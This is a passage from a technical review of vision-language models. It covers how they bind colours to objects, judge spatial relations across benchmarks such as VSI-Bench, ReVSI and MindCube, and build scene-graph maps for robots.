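Models with the single-vector design can avoid this failure. The same researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic two-object scenes, and with enough variety these models recognised combinations they had never encountered. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them in training to do this. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. A formula that included products of features fitted the successful models' vectors much better than one with sums alone. It is unknown whether web photographs and their captions could provide enough variety.

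### How a VLM retrieves an object's colour

A VLM has access to the separate image tokens, but it still has to use the right ones. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, does this. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the last one. It did so in three stages:

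1. In layers 5 to 15, the caption's words for each object pick up the position of that object in the image.
2. In layers 18 to 21, a set of attention heads computes the position of the object that the caption hasn't described yet.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads use this position to attend to the matching image tokens and retrieve the object's colour and shape.

An object's position works like a label that ties its features together. It contains no information about colour or shape, so the same label can be used for any object in that place.

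To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the labels. They used images with four objects and asked for the colour of one of them by naming its shape. Attention selects image tokens by comparing a query with each token's key, so a position label should be part of the key. For two positions A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images and called it D. They then changed the keys in a new image:

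K′(A) = K(A) + D

K′(B) = K(B) − D

The tokens at A now carried the label for B, and those at B carried the label for A, but the colours stayed where they were. If the square was at A, the model should match label A to the tokens at B and answer with the colour of the object there. Swapping the labels in layers 21 to 28 produced this result 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. Swapping them in earlier layers was far less effective.

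This mechanism also accounts for some of the model's errors. When objects share colours and shapes, the position labels in the model's activations are weaker. In grids of nine objects, accuracy fell from 99% when every object looked different to 89% when they shared features, and in grids of sixteen from 79% to 59%. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the activations at layer 18 with averages from the easier images that had the same target position. Accuracy rose to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss. Weak position labels therefore cause a good part of the errors, but the researchers couldn't say why shared features weaken them. They studied only one model, using simple shapes on grids.

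### Error rates in photographs

*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often models attribute one object's colour to another. The benchmark has 524 images with rows of three to six similar objects, such as cars or cups, with questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" A wrong answer counts as a misbinding if it matches the colour of another object in the row.

Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 80.1% of the questions correctly, and 5.8% of its answers were misbindings. For Qwen3-VL-Plus the figures were 81.5% and 9.3%. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how often they mix up objects. Across five open models, misbindings ranged from 13.7% to 34.0% of all answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest rate, and misbindings were about three quarters of its errors.

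About 81% of the misbindings came from an object next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete, but most of the rows have only three objects, so many errors would involve a neighbour by chance. In a row of n objects, a wrong object picked at random is next to the target with probability 2/n, which averages about 60% across the benchmark. About a quarter of the questions also mention a neighbour of the target, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", which makes the neighbour's colour a likely wrong answer. The pattern is probably real but weaker than the 81% suggests.

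Accuracy is much lower in crowded scenes. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used images in which each target had on average 48 other objects of the same kind around it. The questions single out one object with a long description, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white", and ask about one of its attributes. These are some of the results from October 2026:

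| Who answered | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 50.3% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low effort | 46.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low effort | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Most common answer for each type of question | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Some open models barely beat the constant baseline in the last row. The two Gemini 3 models did far better on the synthetic images than on the real ones, and Mundra and colleagues could not explain why. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and the Gemini 3 models ran at low effort, so the table may understate what the best current models can do.

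The models made most of their errors on fine details. On average, they answered 26% of questions about a pillow's type incorrectly, compared with 78% of questions about its colour.

A wrong answer here can also mean that the model picked the wrong object and then read its colour correctly. To separate this error from misreading the colour, the researchers marked the target in the image instead of describing it in words, which raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Cropping the image around the target raised the average accuracy of 13 open models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%, depending on the size of the crop. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the object, but even with most of the distractors cropped out, these models got about half the questions wrong.

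### Pointing before answering

If marking the target helps, a model might benefit from marking objects for itself. People who have to judge a crowded scene quickly sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another, and they avoid these errors by attending to one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether pointing, in which a model writes out the coordinates of each object, helps VLMs avoid the same errors.

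In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects that share a colour or a shape have partly overlapping representations. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

They then examined Molmo-7B, which had already learned to point. As it wrote the coordinates of each object, its attention settled on that object and then moved to the next. Its attention matched the object most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention pattern for one point with that for another, the model tended to write the other point's coordinates. They traced this effect to a few attention heads in that layer, which they named search heads. The model also kept track of its progress. If they moved its attention ahead to a later object, it carried on from there and skipped the ones in between, but if they moved its attention back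 to an earlier object, it didn't start counting again from that point.

Molmo's attention developed this behavior even though its training covered only the written coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and disabling even a few of them substantially reduced accuracy.

To find out whether pointing improves binding, Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways. One version learned to give the answer directly. The other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both versions trained on the same kinds of scene and then faced scenes outside that range:

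- **Visual search.** The models learned to say whether a particular coloured letter was present among 50 letters, with at most one copy of the target. Both were nearly perfect at this. When the test images had more copies, only the pointing version stayed accurate, although extra copies should make the target easier to find.
- **Counting.** The models trained on images with up to 10 objects and then had to count 11 to 15. The pointing version continued to do well, while the direct version fell to 0% on the larger counts.

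The direct version had evidently learned something narrower than searching or counting, but the 0% may exaggerate the difference. That version never had to answer with a number above 10 in training, whereas the pointing version numbers its points as it goes, so the last number is also the count.

A longer prompt didn't fix the direct version, and replacing the coordinates with dots gave worse results. Writing each object's location before its features worked better than the reverse order, which fits the mechanism in Qwen2-VL, where the model uses an object's position to retrieve its colour and shape.

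Pointing helped less on photographs. The pointing version again did better on larger counts, but both versions did poorly even on counts they had trained on. Training relied on worked examples that a program generated for each task, using the known position, shape and colour of every object. Haputhanthri and colleagues think this is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks, and they leave open how a model could learn to point whenever a question requires it.

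### Object slots

Another approach is to separate the objects before the language model receives the image. Slot attention, introduced in 2020, replaces the image tokens with a small set of vectors called slots, each of which should end up representing one object. Slot k takes information from patch i with the weight

aₖᵢ = exp(qₖ · kᵢ) / Σₘ exp(qₘ · kᵢ)

where qₖ is the slot's query, kᵢ is the patch's key, and the sum runs over all the slots. In ordinary attention, the weights that one query gives to all the tokens add up to one. Here the weights that all the slots give to one patch add up to one, so the slots compete for it. Each slot then averages the patches it has won, and the process repeats a few times. Ideally the mug's redness and its shape end up in one slot and the blue of the napkin in another.

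Several researchers had suggested slots as a remedy for binding failures in VLMs. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues tested this idea in *Lost in the Slots* (November 2026) by connecting four slot-based encoders to existing language models and comparing the slots with the ordinary image tokens they came from. The slots did worse in nearly every comparison. With the language model Phi-4 and DINOv2 features, ordinary tokens scored 86.8% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from the image, while FT-DINO, one of the stronger slot methods, scored 82.5%. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes, ordinary tokens scored 65.5% and FT-DINO scored 43.9%.

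These encoders normally use seven slots, which may be too few for a busy kitchen, but raising the number to 144 didn't close the gap. To find where the information was lost, Dev and colleagues kept FT-DINO's division of the image into seven regions and replaced each slot with the average of the DINOv2 features in its region. A probe then identified the object's category 61.2% of the time, up from 49.1% with the slots, so the slots had lost information that a simple average kept. Slots also weakened the position signal that Assouel and colleagues had found in Qwen2-VL. The correlation between the language model's activations and the object's position reached about 0.25 with ordinary tokens but stayed below 0.13 with slots.

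The slots' regions were still useful. When Dev and colleagues used plain averages throughout, FT-DINO's more accurate regions led to better answers than another method's. A design that separates objects well and keeps the original features might therefore help.

Ordinary tokens also have a weakness, because they let irrelevant objects interfere with the answer. Blacking out everything in the image except the objects named in the question raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE from 78.7% to 81.9%. Part of this gain may be an artefact. If the named object is absent, the detector that chooses what to keep may find nothing, and an entirely black image makes "no" an easy answer. On CV-Bench, which asks about objects that are present, the gain was 0.9 points.

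The interference could arise in the encoder, if the tokens for the mug absorb information from the objects around it, or later in the language model. Dev and colleagues tested this by combining tokens from the original and blacked-out images. When the tokens for the relevant objects came from the blacked-out image and the background tokens from the original, accuracy on POPE was 79.1%, hardly better than before. The reverse combination reached 81.5%, nearly the full gain. This places most of the interference in the language model, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that the image tokens hold nearly all the binding information. Removing the irrelevant tokens altogether helped even more on POPE but did worse on CV-Bench, possibly because it disrupted the spatial layout many of that benchmark's questions depend on.

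## Judging spatial relations and layout

Once a model has found the red mug, it may still have to work out where the mug is relative to other things. Researchers call this spatial reasoning, but the term covers several tasks that need different information:

| Task | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional relation | Is the mug left of the kettle? | Positions in the image |
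| Depth and distance | How far is the mug from the kettle? | Positions in space, in metres |
| Containment and support | Is the mug in the dishwasher? | Contact, and which surfaces enclose the mug |
| Another viewpoint | Is the mug on the left of the person across the table? | Where the person is and which way they face |
| Layout from several views | What is behind the camera in the second photograph? | How the views fit together |

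A single image shows two-dimensional relations directly, but not depth. An object's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance, so a mug 8 cm wide at one metre covers as many pixels across as a 16 cm bowl at two metres. To judge the distance, a model has to use the typical width of mugs or other cues, such as height in the picture, since higher things tend to be farther away. Containment is also ambiguous, because the mug's bounding box lies inside the dishwasher's box whether the mug is in the rack or on the floor in front of the machine.

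### Reference frames

"Left" has no meaning without a reference frame, which is a point of view with a forward direction. Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) and faces along the y-axis, with x increasing to its right. The mug is at (−0.3, 1), which is one metre ahead and 30 cm to the robot's left. A person at (0, 2) faces the robot. To get the mug's position in the person's frame, subtract the person's position and turn the result by 180°:

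(−0.3, 1) − (0, 2) = (−0.3, −1)

(−0.3, −1) turned by 180° = (0.3, 1)

For the person, the mug is one metre ahead and 30 cm to the right. If they ask for "the mug on my right" and the robot uses its own frame, it will reach to the wrong side. If the person is at the side of the table, their frame is rotated 90° from the robot's, so their left and right correspond to the robot's near and far.

Objects can also supply a frame of reference. *COMFORT*, a test from *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), includes scenes with a car and a human listener, so "left of the car" can refer to the camera's left, the listener's or the car's own. A ball has no front, and languages differ in what they count as "in front of" one. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which VLMs defaulted to the camera's viewpoint when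 the question didn't specify a frame.

### How position reaches the model

Captions give a model little training in spatial relations. Someone who captions a photograph of a kitchen has no reason to write that the mug is left of the kettle, and CLIP can usually pick the right caption from a batch without representing that relation.

A VLM can get information about direction from the content of the patches, the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch, and the order and numbering of the image tokens in the language model. Many recent encoders use a rotary code, which rotates each patch's query and key by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. The match between two patches therefore depends on how far apart they are and in which direction.

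Cui and colleagues tested these routes by mirroring one at a time. In a grid W patches wide, they replaced each column number w in the encoder's position code with

w′ = W − 1 − w

Mirroring the column numbers assigned to image patches relabels a patch in column 10 of a 64-column grid as column 53, without moving its pixels. With this change, three models' answers to left–right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark matched their answers for a flipped photograph 84% to 93% of the time. Mirroring the numbering in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of answers, though this is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, where the edit only slightly affects the computation.

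The 84% to 93% flip rate overstates the evidence, because with two possible answers any disturbance that changes the answer looks like a successful flip. Shifting the code by half a grid also flipped most answers. Random rearrangements give better evidence, since they flipped answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it. The models therefore seem to judge left and right largely from the encoder's code.

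"On" and "under" may depend more on the content of the image than "left" and "right" do. A mug on a table looks different from a mug under one, whereas a mug looks much the same on either side of a kettle. The experiments gave some support for this, but by a stricter count the difference was clear only in InternVL3-2B.

Position information can also get lost later. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that VLMs attach an object's position to the word for that object, and traced some failures to wrong positions at this stage. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that image token vectors can be so large that they mask the position signal, and found that scaling them down improved spatial answers. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the remaining errors mostly came from models giving the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example,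 a model would answer that the mug is left of the kettle and also that the kettle is left of the mug. This resembles attribute-binding failures, but involves a relation instead of a colour.

### Where attention falls

A model may also draw on the wrong part of the image. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a VLM's initial attention often follows expectations from training that may not fit the image. To test whether this matters, they changed the attention while the model was answering.

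The AdaptVis method multiplies the attention scores of the image tokens by a factor α before the model converts them into weights. If two regions have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are normally 73% and 27%. With α = 2 they become 88% and 12%, and with α = 0.5 they become 62% and 38%. AdaptVis sharpens attention when the model is confident in its answer and spreads it out when the model is not.

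Correcting misdirected attention raised the score of LLaVA-1.6, an open model, from 48.2% to 98.2% on one test without retraining. The gains on the seven other measures in the same comparison were between 3.4 and 10.4 points. Misdirected attention can therefore cause most of the errors on a particular test, but it usually causes a smaller share.

Later work found errors that attention doesn't explain. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) added a third spatial option to questions that a model had answered correctly with two, which led the model to a wrong answer. The model's attention stayed on the two objects, and a probe could still recover the true relation from its activations. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) disabled different parts of the computation and found that blocking attention to the reference object mattered for only two of seven groups of relations, adjacency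 and direction. For proximity and for topological relations such as containment, the errors were more closely linked to how the model had encoded the objects' positions.

### VSI-Bench

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench to test whether models can understand a whole room from a video. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Four of its eight tasks concern arrangement (counting objects, comparing distances, judging directions and completing a route), three require a measurement (object size, room size or distance), and one concerns the order in which objects first appear. The direction questions require a change of reference frame. In one, the model must answer as if standing at the stove and facing the TV, and work out whether a stool is ahead or behind and on which side.

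The benchmark gives partial credit for numerical answers. It compares the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of limits that the error is below. If the true distance is 5 metres and the model answers 4.1, the error is 18%, which is below seven of the limits, so the answer scores 70%.

People averaged 79% on a subset of 400 questions, 33 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model as of December 2024. People scored 94% to 100% on the tasks about arrangement and order. The gap was much narrower on measurement tasks, which people also find hard. Seven of the twelve open models scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the task.

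Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 of Gemini's wrong answers and the explanations it gave afterwards. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning rather than to misrecognised objects or faulty logic, though the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Asking Gemini to think step by step lowered its average score by about 4%.

The newest scores are much higher. *Render to Reason* (2026) reported 75.3% in October for a model based on Qwen3-VL, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3% in November for a model with 10 billion parameters. These figures are close to the human score of 79%, although people answered only the subset.

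### Answering without the image

Some of that progress may have little to do with vision. Three of the benchmark's creators have since found that a model can learn to answer many of its questions from the text alone. The original study had suggested that the questions required the video, because models that answered without it did worse than the constant baseline.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four fifths of the VSI-Bench questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until it had answered every question. Its score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. Over half of the counting answers are "2", and some kinds of object vary so little in size that a model can answer size questions from the object's name. CV-Bench has similar patterns. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention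 them.

A model can learn the patterns in a test's questions without seeing the test, because training questions generated in the same way share them. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

VSI-Bench-Debiased removes the questions that are easiest to guess, keeping 2,362 of the original 5,130. The fine-tuned model's score falls from 44.7% to 32.0% without video, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The filtering also changed the mix of questions, so the researchers don't offer this version as a replacement for the full benchmark. Models from 2026 keep most of their advantage on it. For example, the larger model in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) scored 63.3% on the original and 57.0% on the debiased version.

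*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) raised a related objection to VSI-SUPER, a successor that uses much longer videos, because a simple system called NoSense did well on its recall task. The benchmark's creators replied that a model should not know the question while it watches, so a tool designed for that one search misses the purpose of the test. They also acknowledged that their own model failed on a counting test and described the benchmark as a first step.

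### ReVSI

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReVSI*, found more basic faults in VSI-Bench. Its answers come from 3D scans that sometimes miss objects visible in the video or get their sizes wrong. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of each video, which may not show the object in question. The researchers labelled 381 scenes by hand, wrote new questions with more varied answers, and matched each question to the frames the model receives.

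| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8% | 53.3% |
| Cambrian-S-7B, trained for spatial tasks | 67.5% | 49.1% |

In one test, researchers removed every video frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct answer was zero. People were right every time, GPT-5.2 was right 74.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, and Cambrian-S-7B 1.1%. When the video was completely black, Cambrian-S-7B never answered zero.

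*SpatialSpeak* (September 2026) reports the highest ReVSI score in later papers, 62.8%, for a system built on a model with only 4 billion parameters. The gap with people has narrowed most for measurements. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3% on object size but 56.0% on relative direction and 56.4% on routes, which both require changing the reference frame. People were nearly perfect on the equivalent tasks in VSI-Bench.

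### MindCube

MindCube tests whether a model can infer a layout from a few photographs. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, built it from 3,268 images and 21,154 questions, most of which concern something outside the current view. The camera moves in one of three ways:

- **Rotation:** it turns on the spot, so each photograph shows a different side of the room.
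- **Around:** it moves around a group of objects, and some of them hide others.
- **Among:** it circles a central object, and each photograph shows that object in front of a different neighbour.

A typical question asks whether someone who stands at the first viewpoint, turns right and walks forward will get closer to the window.

DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 47.6% on the full benchmark, where guessing gives about 32%. People scored 94.6% on a smaller subset. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 93.3%, close to the human average, on the rotation questions, in which the camera turns on the spot. It scored only 34.2%, barely above chance, on the "among" questions, which require combining views from different places and make up 86% of the benchmark.

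Combining views was still difficult in June 2026. *S-Agent* (2026), a system in which a VLM calls spatial tools, scored highest in its comparison on MMSI-Bench, another multi-view test, with an average of 46.4%.

### Spatial training data and 3D encoders

If captions rarely describe spatial relations, developers can generate text that does. SpatialVLM, a Google system from 2024, popularised this approach. Software finds the objects in ordinary photographs, estimates their depth, calculates distances and directions, and turns the results into questions and answers. *Cambrian-S* (2025) applied the idea to video with the VSI-590K dataset.

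The benefit doesn't always carry over to other spatial tasks. Wang and colleagues tested two open models trained in the style of SpatialVLM on MindCube. SpaceQwen scored 33.3%, compared with 33.2% for the Qwen model it is based on. SpaceMantis scored 22.8%, compared with 41.1% for the original Mantis.

Another approach adds an encoder trained to recover 3D geometry, so that the language model receives information about depth and camera position along with the usual image tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared several specialised models with the general models they came from:

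| Model and method | Change on VSI-Bench | Change on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-3R-7B, added 3D encoder | +24.6 points | +19.3 points |
| VST-7B, spatial training data | +32.6 points | +13.8 points |
| SpaceR-7B, reinforcement learning | +5.8 points | −3.4 points |

On ReVSI, the corrected test, most of the gain from VLM-3R's 3D encoder remained, while the gain from spatial training data alone shrank by more than half. VLM-3R was also trained on spatial questions, though, so its gain can't all be attributed to the encoder. The model answered correctly only 4.1% of the time when the object to be counted was missing. More data of the same kind helped little. Spatial-MLLM, which also has a 3D encoder, gained 0.4 points on ReVSI from six times as many training examples.

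Newer systems combine sources of geometry or train the model to predict it. *SpatialDuet* (2026) sends each question to a model specialised in either measurement or geometry. It scored 64.1% on VSI-Bench, 6.9 points above Cambrian-S-3B, with gains of 22 points on room size and 11 on relative direction. *Render to Reason* trains a model to predict what an unseen view would contain, and *SpatialSpeak* first trains its model to reconstruct the scene. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking from 55.9% to 60.2% on ReVSI without extra training.

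### Writing out a map before answering

A model can also write down the layout before it answers. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the objects from a video on a 10 × 10 grid, which they called a cognitive map. For objects close together, the distance on the map was right to within one square 64% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily as the objects got farther apart, and reached zero for those at opposite ends of the grid.

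Gemini answered 46% of relative-distance questions correctly without a map, 56% with its own map and 66% with a correct one. A correct map on a finer grid raised its score to 78%. These scores are all multiples of two, which would fit a test on the 50 relative-distance questions in the human subset, so the ten-point gain from Gemini's own map may come from only five questions. The smaller LLaVA-Video-7B did worse with its own map, falling from 40% to 32%.

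On MindCube, Wang and colleagues first gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a correct map and asked for an immediate answer. Its accuracy dropped from 37.8% to 32.0%. They then trained it in several ways and tested it on 1,050 questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Maps with every relation right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 52.7% | – |
| Written reasoning | 55.4% | – |
| Map | 54.3% | 45.5% |
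| Map, then reasoning | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Map, then reasoning, plus reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 35.3% |

Map-then-reason training raised the score from 37.8% to 57.8%, according to the paper's abstract, but ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers accounts for 15 of those 20 points. Adding the map to written reasoning gained only 2.4 points, which could be chance on a test of this size.

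The effect was larger when the training maps always listed objects in the same spatial order. Models trained to draw a map and then reason scored 60.8%, compared with 53.5% for those trained on reasoning alone, and reinforcement learning raised the map-then-reason score to 70.7%. The fixed order makes maps easier to produce, perhaps through a shortcut. The model trained only to draw maps got every relation right in 89% of cases but answered only 54.4% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors came from failing to use the map.

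## Building a stored map of objects and their relations

A robot that turns from the table to the dishwasher can no longer see the mug on the table. If it keeps only the current camera image, it has no record of the mug or of anything in the next room. It could keep every image, but at one image per second and Gemma 3's 256 tokens per image, that adds up to about 920,000 tokens an hour. A planner also needs a stable name for each object, so that the same mug is called mug_1 in every image and a different mug gets a different name.

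A scene graph is a stored structure whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations between them. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines a three-dimensional scene graph as one in which each node is also tied to the region of space it occupies. Many graphs have layers, in which a building contains floors, floors contain rooms, and rooms contain objects. A graph is open-vocabulary if its labels aren't limited to a predefined list.

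### ConceptGraphs

Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, built open-vocabulary graphs from existing models, without training new ones. The system takes a series of colour images with a depth reading for each pixel, and it needs to know where the camera was and which way it faced. It then works as follows:

1. **Segment.** The segmentation model SAM outlines each region that looks like a separate thing, without naming it.
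2. **Compute features.** CLIP's image encoder turns each masked region into a vector.
3. **Project.** The depth readings place the region's pixels in 3D space.
4. **Merge.** The system matches the region to an object already in the map or adds a new one.
5. **Caption.** After the last frame, the VLM LLaVA describes each object in up to ten of its best views, and GPT-4 condenses the descriptions into one caption.
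6. **Infer relations.** GPT-4 labels the links between neighbouring objects, for example "mug on table".

The projection uses the geometry of a pinhole camera. A pixel in column u with depth Z lies at a sideways distance of

X = (u − c)Z / f

from the camera's axis, where c is the image's centre column and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose c is 320, f is 600, and a pixel on the mug is in column 440 at a depth of 1.5 metres. Then X = 120 × 1.5 / 600 = 0.3, so the mug is 30 cm to the right. The same formula applied to rows gives its height. If the camera is at (4, 2) on the floor plan and faces along the y-axis, the mug is at (4.3, 3.5).

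Seen from the other side of the table, the mug has a different image column and depth but should get the same map position. Computing that position correctly depends on knowing the camera's pose accurately. If the robot's estimate of its heading is off by 5°, an object 1.5 metres away shifts on the map by about 13 cm, more than the width of a mug.

To decide whether a new region belongs to a stored object, ConceptGraphs adds a score for appearance to a score for position:

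φ = (1 + a · b)/2 + r

Here a and b are the feature vectors of the region and the object, scaled to length one, and r is the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 cm of a point in the object. The region joins the object with the highest φ if that score is above 1.1, and otherwise becomes a new node. A second view of the mug with a · b = 0.8 and r = 0.6 scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so it merges with the mug's node. The napkin underneath, with a · b = 0.5 and r = 0.15 relative to the mug, scores 0.9 and gets its own node.

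The appearance score can't exceed 1, so a region must overlap an object by more than 10% to merge with it, however similar they look. This keeps identical mugs at opposite ends of a table separate, but a mug shifted 13 cm by a heading error is stored twice. An overlap above 60% is enough for a merge even when a · b is zero, so a spoon lying in a bowl could be merged into the bowl's node.

Relations are a weaker part of the design. ConceptGraphs measures how much the objects' 3D boxes overlap and keeps only enough links to connect all the objects in a tree. With 50 objects, it keeps 49 links out of 1,225 possible pairs. GPT-4 then labels each link using the two objects' captions and positions, without seeing the images, so it must rely partly on how such objects are usually arranged.

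In seven scanned rooms and offices, human raters judged 71% of the object captions and 88% of the relations correct. They found between zero and five duplicates per scene. LLaVA, a 2023 model, caused most of the caption errors. These figures measure the accuracy of what the graph contains, not how much it leaves out, and Gu and colleagues report that the system sometimes misses small or thin objects.

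GPT-4 receives a text entry for each object in the graph, giving its number, size, position, label and caption. In a scan of a real laboratory, it found the right object for all 30 test queries. Matching the queries directly against CLIP's features worked for all ten plain descriptions, four of the ten queries about what an object could be used for, and none of the ten that involved negation, such as a request for a drink other than soda.

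### SayPlan

Listing every object becomes impractical for a whole building. The GPT-4 version used for ConceptGraphs had a context of about 8,000 tokens, and the graph of one office floor in *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) took up 6,731 tokens. *SayPlan* therefore starts with a collapsed graph that shows only the top layer, which reduces the office graph to 878 tokens and the graph of a three-storey house from 6,598 to 1,817.

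GPT-4 searches the graph by expanding nodes to see their contents and collapsing irrelevant ones. For the mug instruction, it might expand the kitchen, find the mug and the dishwasher, and leave the bathroom collapsed. It then writes a plan, and a conventional path planner fills in the route between rooms. A simulator runs the plan on the graph and checks each step against stored facts, such as whether a door is open. If the plan puts the mug into a closed dishwasher, GPT-4 gets an error message and revises the plan, up to five times.

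Rana and colleagues tested SayPlan on the office, which had 37 rooms, and the house, which had 28. GPT-4 found the relevant part of the graph in 86.7% of simple searches and 73.3% of complex ones. GPT-3.5 almost never did. For planning, they compared SayPlan with two versions that lacked the simulator check:

| Measure | SayPlan | Better of the two versions without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks: plan can be carried out | 100% | 80.0% |
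| Simple tasks: plan is right for the goal | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Long tasks: plan can be carried out | 86.6% | 13.3% |
| Long tasks: plan is right for the goal | 73.3% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 15 tasks, so the seven-point difference in the last row amounts to one task. The check mainly makes plans executable. It can't catch errors in the graph, because it tests the plan against the same graph that GPT-4 used to write the plan. If someone has moved the mug but the graph still shows it in its old place, a plan to fetch it from there will pass.

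GPT-4 also consistently failed at requests such as finding a bathroom without a toilet, although it had handled negation in ConceptGraphs. Confirming that a room has no toilet requires checking everything in it, while rejecting soda requires reading only one caption. Some complex searches failed because GPT-4 miscounted objects or misjudged distances.

### Agentic Scene Policies

Ordinary software can do the counting and measuring instead. Morin, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Scene Policies*, gave a language model no direct access to either the map or the camera. It sees only the names of objects it has retrieved, such as red_ball_0, and learns everything else by calling tools:

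- **Meaning.** A retrieval tool uses CLIP to find the three stored objects closest to a description, and Gemini 2.5 confirms which of them fit.
- **Space.** Other tools calculate sizes, distances, and left–right relations from the objects' 3D points.
- **Affordances.** An interaction tool finds the part to act on, such as a handle or button, and selects a movement skill.

To pick up the larger of two mugs, the model would retrieve both, query their sizes, and call the interaction tool on the larger one. The system builds the map with ConceptGraphs' merging method. In the tabletop version, it rebuilds the map when an object's position becomes uncertain, for instance after a failed grasp.

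Morin and colleagues ran 540 trials on 15 tabletop tasks, with ten attempts per method at each task. Their map-based system did better than two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0-FAST and π0.5, on 13 of the 15. The VLAs, which had not been fine-tuned for the tasks, succeeded about 20% of the time overall and made some progress in 67% and 75% of cases respectively. The map-based system also used a different robot arm, had depth readings and could retry up to three times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map. The system was limited to a fixed set of skills and couldn't do tasks such as folding a shirt, which VLAs can learn from demonstrations.

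Perception accounted for 31 of the map-based system's failures. One recurring problem was that the system merged separate objects. The researchers found it hard to choose merging settings that worked for every task and tolerated errors in the depth readings.

### Errors in stored maps

Each stage of building a graph depends on the one before it, so a bad mask can lead to a wrong node, a wrong caption and then a wrong relation. Rotondi and colleagues list duplicated, fragmented and missing nodes among the resulting errors. Some objects, such as built-in furniture, have no clear boundary. Some relations are hard to see, such as which lamp a light switch controls.

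In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how much a simpler kind of graph retains. A simulated agent walked through two to seven rooms while MomaGraph-R1, a VLM trained to produce scene graphs, described each frame. Software merged the descriptions by room and type of object, without 3D positions. On average, the graphs recorded 24.1% of the types of object visible in a frame, and only 8.3% of the small ones even within 1.5 metres. They recorded only 1.1% of relations. The room label changed 13.6 times per walk, although the agent changed rooms only 2.1 times.

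Higher-resolution images and a prompt listing the allowed object names roughly doubled the share of objects found. A further correction removed or renamed object types that the model often got wrong. This made the object lists more accurate but the graph slightly less useful as a memory. The share of questions that a fixed set of rules could answer from the graph fell from 36.2% to 35.2%, because the correction deleted some objects the questions were about.

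The researchers also divided each walk into rooms by using the simulator's record of when the agent passed through a door, which a real robot would have to estimate. They then trained MomaGraph-R1 to answer multiple-choice questions after the walk, with a blank image and different memories:

| Memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| Original graphs | 71.4% |
| Repaired graphs | 75.9% |
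| Perfect graphs from the simulator | 83.4% |

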